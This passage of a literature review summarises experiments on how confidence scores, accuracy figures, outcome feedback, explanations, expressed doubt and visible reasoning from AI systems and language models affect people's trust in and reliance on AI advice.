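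Correction is also difficult when scores are wrong in no consistent direction. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people twenty logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled "high," "medium" or "low" confidence. On eight puzzles, right answers had high confidence and wrong answers had low confidence. On seven others, this was reversed. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of this gap.

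### How much feedback explains

The best evidence that feedback matters comes from an experiment that varied a model's accuracy rather than its confidence scores. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

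*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that people learned which advisers were accurate and well calibrated even without being told the correct answers. They could compare the advice with their own judgment, as people did in Lu and Yin's experiments, but this works less well on tasks where people are often wrong themselves, such as recognizing cities.

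Feedback does not guarantee that people will correct for misleading confidence scores. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to identify 192 blurry images with help from one of three AI models, and showed them the correct answer every time. Seeing confidence scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate model but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, whose scores were also the most poorly calibrated. The researchers could not tell whether the model's low accuracy or its poor calibration caused the drop.

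Feedback probably worked so well in the dot experiment because the pattern was easy to see. Right and wrong answers had very different scores, and people could learn something from almost every trial. Where scores are off by only 10 points, as in the city experiment, people would need far more feedback to notice. No experiment described here varied the feedback while keeping the same misleading scores, so it is unclear how much of the difference feedback explains.

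### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people don't use calibrated confidence scores well, a designer could change the scores to suit them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) with four tasks, such as naming the period of a painting or detecting sarcasm. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time, more often than people working alone, yet people changed their response only about half the time after seeing it.

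Vodrahalli and colleagues used data from these participants to build a model of how people respond to advice. They then searched for the change in confidence that would lead to the best final answers, using this formula:

log odds of displayed score = α × (log odds of original score) + β

Here, the original score is the confidence in the recommended answer, so it is at least 50%. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a score of 60% would appear as 80%. The recommended answer never changes. The best settings made the advice look more confident than it was.

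Half of a new group of participants saw the altered scores, and the other half saw the original ones. Among people in the United Kingdom, final accuracy with the altered scores was 8.5 percentage points higher on paintings and 1.7 points higher on photographs of cities. Across the British and American participants, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009). It tended to be larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. This makes sense because exaggerated scores make people follow all advice more, which helps only if the advice is usually better than their own judgment.

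Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead people, and state that their method is not suitable for practical use. A person may need the true probability to decide, for example, whether a diagnosis is certain enough to justify surgery. A company could also use the method to make people follow advice that benefits the company.

The benefit may not last either. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people would not change how they responded to the AI. But people in the dot experiment learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials, and people in the betting game became more cautious after a few confident errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues say their results do not contradict those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study effects over time. Fregosi and colleagues add that exaggerated confidence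 could lead people to accept more wrong answers when decisions are difficult or the stakes are high.

Designers can also adapt confidence scores to people without making the scores false. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) did this in a card game with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's. In some groups, the researchers skewed which cards players saw so that the players' confidence matched the AI's poorly.

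They then adjusted the AI's scores to be correct on average at each level of the player's own confidence, which is called multicalibration. Suppose when the AI gives a 70% chance of red, the card is red 80% of the time if the player also leans toward red and 60% of the time if the player leans toward black. A multicalibrated AI would display 80% to the first player and 60% to the second. This adjustment led players to make the best choice about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players whose first guess had been the best one and weak for the rest.

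## Experiments that compare forms of transparency on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far varied one form of disclosure, and comparing results across them is risky. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing a model's coefficients did not consistently lead people to follow it more closely, while Yin and colleagues found that reading a high stated accuracy did. Accuracy may matter more to people than internals, but differences between the studies could also explain the results. The first team asked about apartment prices and measured trust in dollars, while the second asked about speed dating and counted yes-or-no answers. People in the first apartment experiment also knew roughly how good the model was before the test began.

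Researchers who vary several forms of disclosure on one task can compare them directly, because the task and the measures of trust are the same for everyone. They can also test whether one form changes the effect of another, which separate experiments cannot show. The comparison still depends on which version of each form they choose. For example, raising a model's stated accuracy from 60% to 90% is a bigger change than raising it from 85% to 90%, and a clear chart may have an effect that a confusing one does not.

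### An early comparison

*The effects of transparency on trust* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) compared forms of transparency ten years before the first apartment experiments. The researchers asked participants to choose six artworks from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam for a short talk about their taste in art. Participants rated some works, and a recommender system then suggested others. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group could click "why?" under each suggestion to read a prediction explanation, which showed what the work had in common with works they had liked, such as the artist or theme. A third group saw a confidence score, a percentage expressing the system's certainty that the work would interest them.

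The analysis covered 60 people. Those who saw explanations included more of the system's suggestions in their final six than those who saw neither explanations nor confidence scores (a median of 2 compared with 1, p = 0.013). They did not report significantly more trust in the system, and they were no more willing to let it choose for them in future. Confidence scores had no significant effect on acceptance or trust.

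The evidence that explanations worked better than confidence scores is weaker than it sounds. People who saw confidence scores also chose a median of 2 suggestions, but with so few participants this could have been chance. Cramer and colleagues used a more lenient, one-sided test for the explanations. They also excluded people in the explanation group who never clicked "why?", which may have left that group with the more engaged participants.

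### Confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy together

In their 2022 experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin varied three forms of disclosure at once. They recruited 1,224 people for the speed-dating task and divided them into eight groups of about 150, one for each combination of these levels:

| Form of disclosure | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Observed accuracy on the first 20 events | 55% | 95% |
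| Confidence scores | all between 50% and 80% | all between 80% and 100% |

Participants saw the model's stated accuracy and a confidence score beside every prediction. After 20 events, they learned how many the model had got right and how many they had got right on their own. They then judged another 20 events, with the model's observed accuracy also on the screen. Rechkemmer and Yin trained four real models to avoid inventing predictions. For the second half, they chose events on which all four models gave the same answers, and 16 of those answers were right.

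Before the feedback, people who saw high confidence scores believed more strongly that the predictions were correct. The difference was 0.72 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) among people whose model was 55% accurate and 0.47 among those whose model was 95% accurate. The scores had at most a small effect on how often people followed the model (*d* up to 0.16), and all of these differences could be due to chance. The scores had no detectable effect on self-reported trust.

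These were the effects after the feedback, again in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Belief that predictions were correct | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | no effect found | no effect found | no effect found |
| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
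| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had the largest effect on every measure except belief. This may be partly because its two levels were 40 percentage points apart, while those of stated accuracy were 30 points apart. But if effects grow in proportion to the gap, a 30-point gap in observed accuracy would still have changed switching by about 0.56, three times as much as stated accuracy did.

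Participants on their own were right on only 54% of the first 20 events, so a model that scored 95% was far better than most of them and one that scored 55% was about as good. This fits earlier evidence that people compare a model's score with their own.

The forms also affected each other. After the feedback, a high stated accuracy made people switch more often and report more trust only if the model had also scored well on the first 20 events. High confidence scores raised people's belief in the predictions more when the stated accuracy was high.

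Confidence scores changed what people believed but not what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest this may be because people switch to the model's answer only if their belief that it is right passes a threshold. Suppose someone disagrees with the model and will switch only if they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a higher confidence score raises their belief from 35% to 42%, they still keep their own answer. Before the feedback, the average difference in belief was about this size (7 percentage points among people whose model was getting 55% right).

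Participants may also have anchored on the confidence score. They used the same scale as the score to rate how likely each prediction was to be correct, so they may have given a number close to the one they had just seen. If so, the effect on belief partly reflects how the researchers asked the question. Participants reported their trust on a different scale at the end of the session, when no score was on the screen.

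### Does confidence change what people do?

Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that people acted on confidence scores, switching to the model's answer more often when the score was above 80%. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the findings conflict because people treat a model's accuracy as a fact and its confidence as only an estimate. They think a confidence score may therefore have more influence when it is the only information people have about the model's performance.

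But in the income experiment, Zhang and colleagues also told participants after every case whether the model had been right and, after the 20 practice cases, how accurate it had been on the last ten. These participants had more detailed evidence about the model's accuracy than anyone in the speed-dating experiment, and they still switched more often when its confidence was high.

A weaker version of the explanation, that prominent accuracy figures draw attention away from confidence scores, could still be true. Rechkemmer and Yin displayed accuracy figures beside every prediction, while participants in the income experiment had to keep count themselves. However, in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) presented both confidence and accuracy in an experiment on loan applications with 288 people, and high confidence still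 significantly increased reliance on the AI.

The designs of the two earlier experiments suggest another explanation, which neither tested. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant in the income experiment scores from the whole range, so they tested whether a person follows a model's more confident predictions more than its less confident ones. Rechkemmer and Yin showed each participant in the speed-dating experiment either only low scores or only high ones, so they tested whether people follow a generally confident model more than a generally less confident one.

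The answers can differ if people judge each score against the others they have seen. A score of 78% would look high to someone whose other scores were between 50% and 80%, while 82% would look low to someone whose scores were between 80% and 100%. If people in both groups switched to the model's answer when its score was high for that model and kept their own when it was low, the groups could have the same average switch fraction even though everyone was using the scores. Rechkemmer and Yin calculated one switch fraction per person for each half of the experiment, so their comparison would not detect this pattern.

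Two other experiments fit this explanation. Confidence had little effect in the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues, where each person saw only one answer. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, each person saw advice with high, medium and low confidence, and the level strongly affected their behavior. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they tended to switch to the right answer if the AI's confidence was high and keep the wrong one if it was low. Neither experiment tests the explanation directly, because Warren and colleagues measured opinions about an answer rather than whether people switched, and Fregosi and colleagues did not vary the range of scores that each person saw.

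The wording may also have mattered. Zhang and colleagues told people how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals, which sounds like a track record. Rechkemmer and Yin explained the score as the chance that the model "believes" its prediction is correct, which sounds like an opinion. If people trust facts more than estimates, they might give the same number more weight in the first form. A small skin-cancer experiment by Cao and colleagues offers some support, since confidence affected switching only when it was shown as a frequency.

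Finally, the scores in the income experiment were well calibrated, while many in the speed-dating experiment were not. Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, half of the groups learned either that a model with scores above 80% had been right only 55% of the time, or that a model with scores below 80% had been right 95% of the time. This gave them a reason to ignore the scores from then on. But the scores already had little effect on switching in the first half, before participants had received any feedback, and poor calibration can't explain that.

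To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show some people the full range of scores and others only part of it, with and without accuracy figures, while keeping the wording and calibration the same. None of the experiments described here did this. The speed-dating experiment found that raising all of a model's scores together had little effect on how often people followed it when they also knew its accuracy. Without such a test, it is too broad to conclude from this result that confidence does not affect behavior.

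### Prediction explanations and confidence scores

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether prediction explanations could serve the same purpose as confidence scores. They used the income task again, but this time participants saw the bar charts of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The researchers compared them with two groups from the first experiment, one that had seen confidence scores and one that had seen only predictions.

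People shown explanations switched to the model's answer about as often as people shown only predictions (p = 0.66), and they did so at a similar rate whether the model's confidence was high or low. People shown confidence scores switched more often than either of the other groups. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, though it was slightly lower with explanations.

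The group that saw explanations and the groups it was compared with had only nine people each. With groups this small, researchers can reliably detect a difference in average switching only if it is very large, about 1.4 standard deviations. The second experiment also recruited its participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned to see an explanation or a confidence score. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these charts were less useful than confidence scores for deciding when to switch, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

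Participants could have recognised an unsure prediction from its chart, because the bars for a higher income and the bars for a lower one nearly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning did not know this and only checked whether the main reasons made sense. In two of the low-confidence cases, the main reason to predict a high income, shown by the longest bar, was marital status. This reason is sensible, and it also appeared in many cases where the model was confident.

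Other kinds of explanation may work better. In the loan experiment, Cau and Spano compared four: similar past cases, each attribute's contribution, a rule that led to the decision, and a counterfactual, which describes a change to the application that would have changed the prediction. Showing each attribute's contribution, as Zhang and colleagues had done, did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of AI help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy and made people rely on the AI more when it was right, though people found them harder to understand.

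Cau and Spano also examined which parts of the screen people prioritized when deciding. The loan details came first, then the explanation, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy came last. Yet high AI confidence significantly increased reliance, so people may not be good at judging which information influences them.

### Prediction explanations and stated accuracy

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan compared explaining a model's predictions with stating its accuracy. Participants read hotel reviews, half from TripAdvisor and half invented by paid writers, and decided whether each was genuine. People without the model's help were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

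Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. Some groups saw the model's prediction with an explanation, which was either similar reviews or a "heatmap" that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model. Another group saw the prediction and read that the model's accuracy was about 87%.

| What participants saw | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
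| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |

On this task, a good explanation increased how often people accepted the model's predictions about as much as stating a high accuracy did. But Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that highlighted words at random. People accepted 73.4% of the predictions with the random heatmap, significantly more than with no heatmap and not far below the 78.7% with the real one. Much of the effect therefore came from showing people some highlighting, whether or not it gave them any information about the model.

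The improvement in accuracy does not show that explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. If a person follows the model on a fraction *f* of the reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their expected accuracy is:

expected accuracy = 0.87 × *f* + 0.13 × (1 − *f*)

The second term accounts for wrong predictions that people reject, since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one. With *f* = 0.787, the result is 71.2%. People who saw the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time, so they gained only about one percentage point by choosing which predictions to follow. Nearly all of their improvement came from more often following a model that was much more accurate than they were.

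Zhang and colleagues interpret these results similarly. They point out that explanations and stated accuracy made people accept more predictions whether the model was right or wrong. People in all five groups that saw predictions accepted right ones somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group that read the accuracy figure and, oddly, the group with the random heatmap.

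This helps explain why the deception experiment found an effect of explanations and the income experiment didn't detect one. The income model was only about 10 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often would have helped them much less. People who can't do a task at all may also be more easily persuaded by predictions that seem to come with reasons. Another possible explanation is sample size, since the deception experiment had 80 people per group and the income experiment had nine.

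### Explanations and outcome feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compares how explanations and observed accuracy affect trust. It is the full version of *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* and describes two preregistered experiments, with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific.

Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, from 0% to 100%. They first judged all twelve couples without help, then saw a model's predictions and could revise their estimates. One group saw no explanation, another saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall, and a third saw a chart of the inputs that mattered most to each prediction. After each revised estimate, half of each group was also told whether that couple had gone on a second date.

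The measure of trust was weight of advice. These are the ranges that plausibly contain the effect of each disclosure (95% confidence intervals, in standard deviations):

| Disclosure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | 0.16 to 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 |
| Explanation of the whole model | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| Explanation of each prediction | −0.004 to 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

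Feedback reliably made people follow the model more. The effect of explanations was smaller and less certain, and it depended on which cases the researchers excluded because the person's first estimate was already close to the model's. The midpoints of the ranges for explanations were 0.09 to 0.15, so the results are compatible with a small positive effect, about a third to a half as large as that of feedback. Feedback and explanations did not detectably strengthen or weaken each other.

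Feedback improved people's estimates less than it increased their trust, and in the second experiment the improvement could have been due to chance. To explain this, Ahn and colleagues examined how far people changed their estimates after seeing the model's prediction. Their version of weight of advice includes direction, so it is negative if people move away from the prediction and greater than 1 if they move past it. Someone who first says 40%, sees a prediction of 60% and changes their answer to 70% has a weight of advice of 1.5.

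With feedback, people moved their estimates past the model's prediction in 21.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% without it, and away from the prediction in 6.6%, compared with 3.2%. Both responses reduced the benefit of the advice. People were more likely to go against the model after following its prediction for a couple and then learning that their own first estimate had been better. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a prediction of, say, 60% was good, so some of these reactions were probably to bad luck.

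As in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, seeing how a model performed affected people's behavior more than the other forms of disclosure did, although the two teams gave feedback in different ways. But neither experiment shows that feedback taught people which individual predictions to trust.

### Differences between users

The same disclosure can help some people and mislead others, and an average may not show this. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested 175 people's knowledge of math, logic and machine learning, then asked them to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people.

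Each participant answered some questions with no recommendation, some with only an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and four short videos, which were sometimes optional and sometimes compulsory. The videos covered how the model worked, the data used to train it, its accuracy on similar images, and its numerical output for the current question. For the animals, this output was the probability the model gave to each answer, which is similar to a confidence score.

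The models were right 72% to 93% of the time in tests, but Suresh and colleagues chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people identified 58% of the animals correctly on their own but only 22% after seeing its recommendation. On the crowd questions, their accuracy fell from 71% to 35%.

Compulsory videos raised agreement with the AI by about 4 percentage points on the animal task, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 8 points on the crowd task. People who had watched any of the four kinds of video agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. This comparison is less reliable because some people chose whether to watch, and those already inclined to trust the AI may have chosen differently. The accuracy figure in the video made no detectable difference to how much people followed the model.

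People's knowledge seemed to matter most for the video about the model's output. Some wrong recommendations came with a warning sign, such as very low probabilities for both animals. After watching this video, people who had scored well on math and logic and knew at least some machine learning tended to reject such recommendations more often. People with low math scores tended to accept them more often, as if any extra information were a reason to trust the AI.

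The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but limited. The five knowledge groups had between 19 and 59 people each, and only one group on each task showed a statistically significant change. Asking people about their expertise would not have been a good substitute for testing it, because more people with low machine learning scores than with medium or high scores called themselves experts in the subject.

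## Experiments with language models

Most of the models in the earlier experiments returned a price, a probability or a yes-or-no answer. A language model returns text, which changes how its internals, accuracy and confidence are shown.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece. Researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score, but chatbots don't usually display one. Users have to judge the model's confidence from wording such as "I'm not sure" or "definitely", which may not match the probabilities.

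A chatbot can also explain its answer, but the explanation is more text from a language model. It may not match the calculation behind the answer, whereas the coefficients of a linear regression are the calculation that produces the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a chatbot's explanation can be readable and persuasive even when it does not match. The same problem affects reasoning traces, the text that many newer models write before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that these traces do not faithfully represent a model's computation, and add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace. Visible reasoning is therefore closer to a prediction explanation than to a view of the model's internals.

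A language model's accuracy is harder to state, because the model answers questions on almost any subject and may do well on one and badly on another. People still tend to generalize from one ability to another, much as they do when judging other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of assuming that a friend who corrects other people's grammar must also be good at constructing sentences.

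### The model's confidence and the user's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence with what users believed it knew. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025), but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint.

The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions to GPT-4o, all much weaker than current models. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

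In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence. The multiple-choice questions were too hard for most participants to answer alone, so they had to judge mainly by the explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between the models and the people. The calibration gap is the difference in how well their confidence matched the answers' actual accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and used this formula:

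calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a person gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of those answers are right. The person gives the other half a 60% chance, and 50% of those are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 percentage points. For all three models, people's calibration error was much larger than the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

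The discrimination gap is the difference in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Separation is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
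| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that was missing from their explanations, but the probabilities were still an imperfect guide to which answers were correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model with well-calibrated confidence that would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones.

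### Longer explanations and matched wording

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 new people explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some contained only the answer and the phrase. The researchers varied the wording independently of the model's internal confidence.

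People thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination scores were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone). Similarly, in Lai and Tan's deception experiment, highlighting random words made people accept more predictions.

The phrases also strongly affected people's confidence, which rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with low internal confidence. In these ratings, both gaps were smaller for all three models than with ordinary explanations.

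This is promising, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot with matched wording. People who did might rely on the phrases more once they found them informative, or might stop noticing them. The researchers also chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best results, though they report similar results with other cutoffs.

Better-matched wording might not lead to better decisions either. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the participants in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, they had no better answer of their own when the model's confidence was low.

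### First-person and impersonal doubt

Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those beginning "I'm sure it's". The rate was 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", which means much the same as "I'm pretty sure it's", so the smaller differences may be noise.

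Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether it matters who seems doubtful. In their preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong.

One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. A second group saw answers of which half began with a first-person phrase, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw answers of which half began with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

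| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct final answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less, gave more correct answers and were less willing to use it than people who saw no expression of doubt. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Neither phrasing significantly changed how trustworthy people rated the system.

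There is only weak evidence that chatbots should express doubt in the first person rather than impersonally. The group that saw first-person doubt and the group that saw impersonal doubt did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the answers without doubt and 70.9% of those with it. In the first-person group, the difference was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%) and could be due to chance.

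The gain in accuracy also depended on the AI's high error rate. The researchers added doubt to answers at random, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. But half of the answers were wrong, so people risked little accuracy by agreeing with the AI less often. With a more accurate AI, random doubt would have made people reject more right answers.

Expressions of doubt may also have helped by prompting people to check the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without it. People with no AI reported searching for 93% of the questions and had the highest accuracy of any group.

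### Showing or hiding the model's reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 752 people on whether reading a model's reasoning helps them notice when it goes wrong. Participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates. They gave an initial answer, saw a recommendation from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and then gave a final answer. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

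For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group saw a short passage of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a longer passage with three arguments for the same recommendation. Chen and colleagues produced both passages by editing Gemini's original reasoning.

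| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, first 20 | Agreement with AI, last 20 | Gain in accuracy from first 20 to last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more, especially when they knew something the AI did not. Longer reasoning had no detectable advantage over shorter reasoning. All groups made better decisions once they had the extra rating, but the groups that saw reasoning improved less.

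Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning made people neglect their own knowledge. The higher agreement with the AI in the second half supports this, but the accuracy figures probably overstate the harm. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when following the AI worked well, so they had less room to improve.

Palod and colleagues examined whether reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

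The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw only the answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
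|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Their judgments were correct as often as those of people who saw two-sided explanations. These figures do not support the paper's abstract, which says that reasoning traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, and that only two-sided explanations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

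The results for the one-sided argument fit the abstract better, since people who saw it accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, and the experiment is too small to show which kind of explanation is best.

People's opinions of the explanations poorly reflected their value. They found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

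### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning by inserting errors into it. Each of the 800 participants read one scenario with a picture, the model's verdict on whether something in the scenario was morally acceptable, and its reasoning for that verdict. Some participants saw reasoning without errors. The others saw reasoning that left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

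| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People often missed an omission, but most noticed a contradiction or an invention, and average trust was lower in the groups shown one of these. An obvious mistake in visible reasoning can therefore lower trust. Every group saw reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether flawed reasoning was better than none.

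Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the odds that someone would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but they did not detectably change trust or agreement with the verdict. But in the experiments by Steyvers and Kim, the wording changed how much people believed the answers.

One possible reason is that each person read only one piece of reasoning and could not compare a confident answer with a doubtful one, as in the earlier chatbot experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues. People may also have strong views on moral questions, which a model's tone may do little to change.

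### Explanations and evidence

A chatbot can show the evidence for its answer alongside or instead of an explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers with help from a language model. For each of eight claims, the model gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty score. Participants could open two documents that the verdict relied on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

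One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model's verdict was "false", with a certainty of 31%. One group saw explanations of the verdict, which described why the documents contradicted the claim. A second group saw explanations of the uncertainty, which pointed out the passages that made the model more or less certain. The third group saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

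The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdict, how confident they were in their decisions or how much they said they trusted the system. People did respond to the score, using 62.6% of the verdicts with scores above 50% and 46.5% of those with lower scores. This agrees with the income experiment, where each person also saw both high and low scores.

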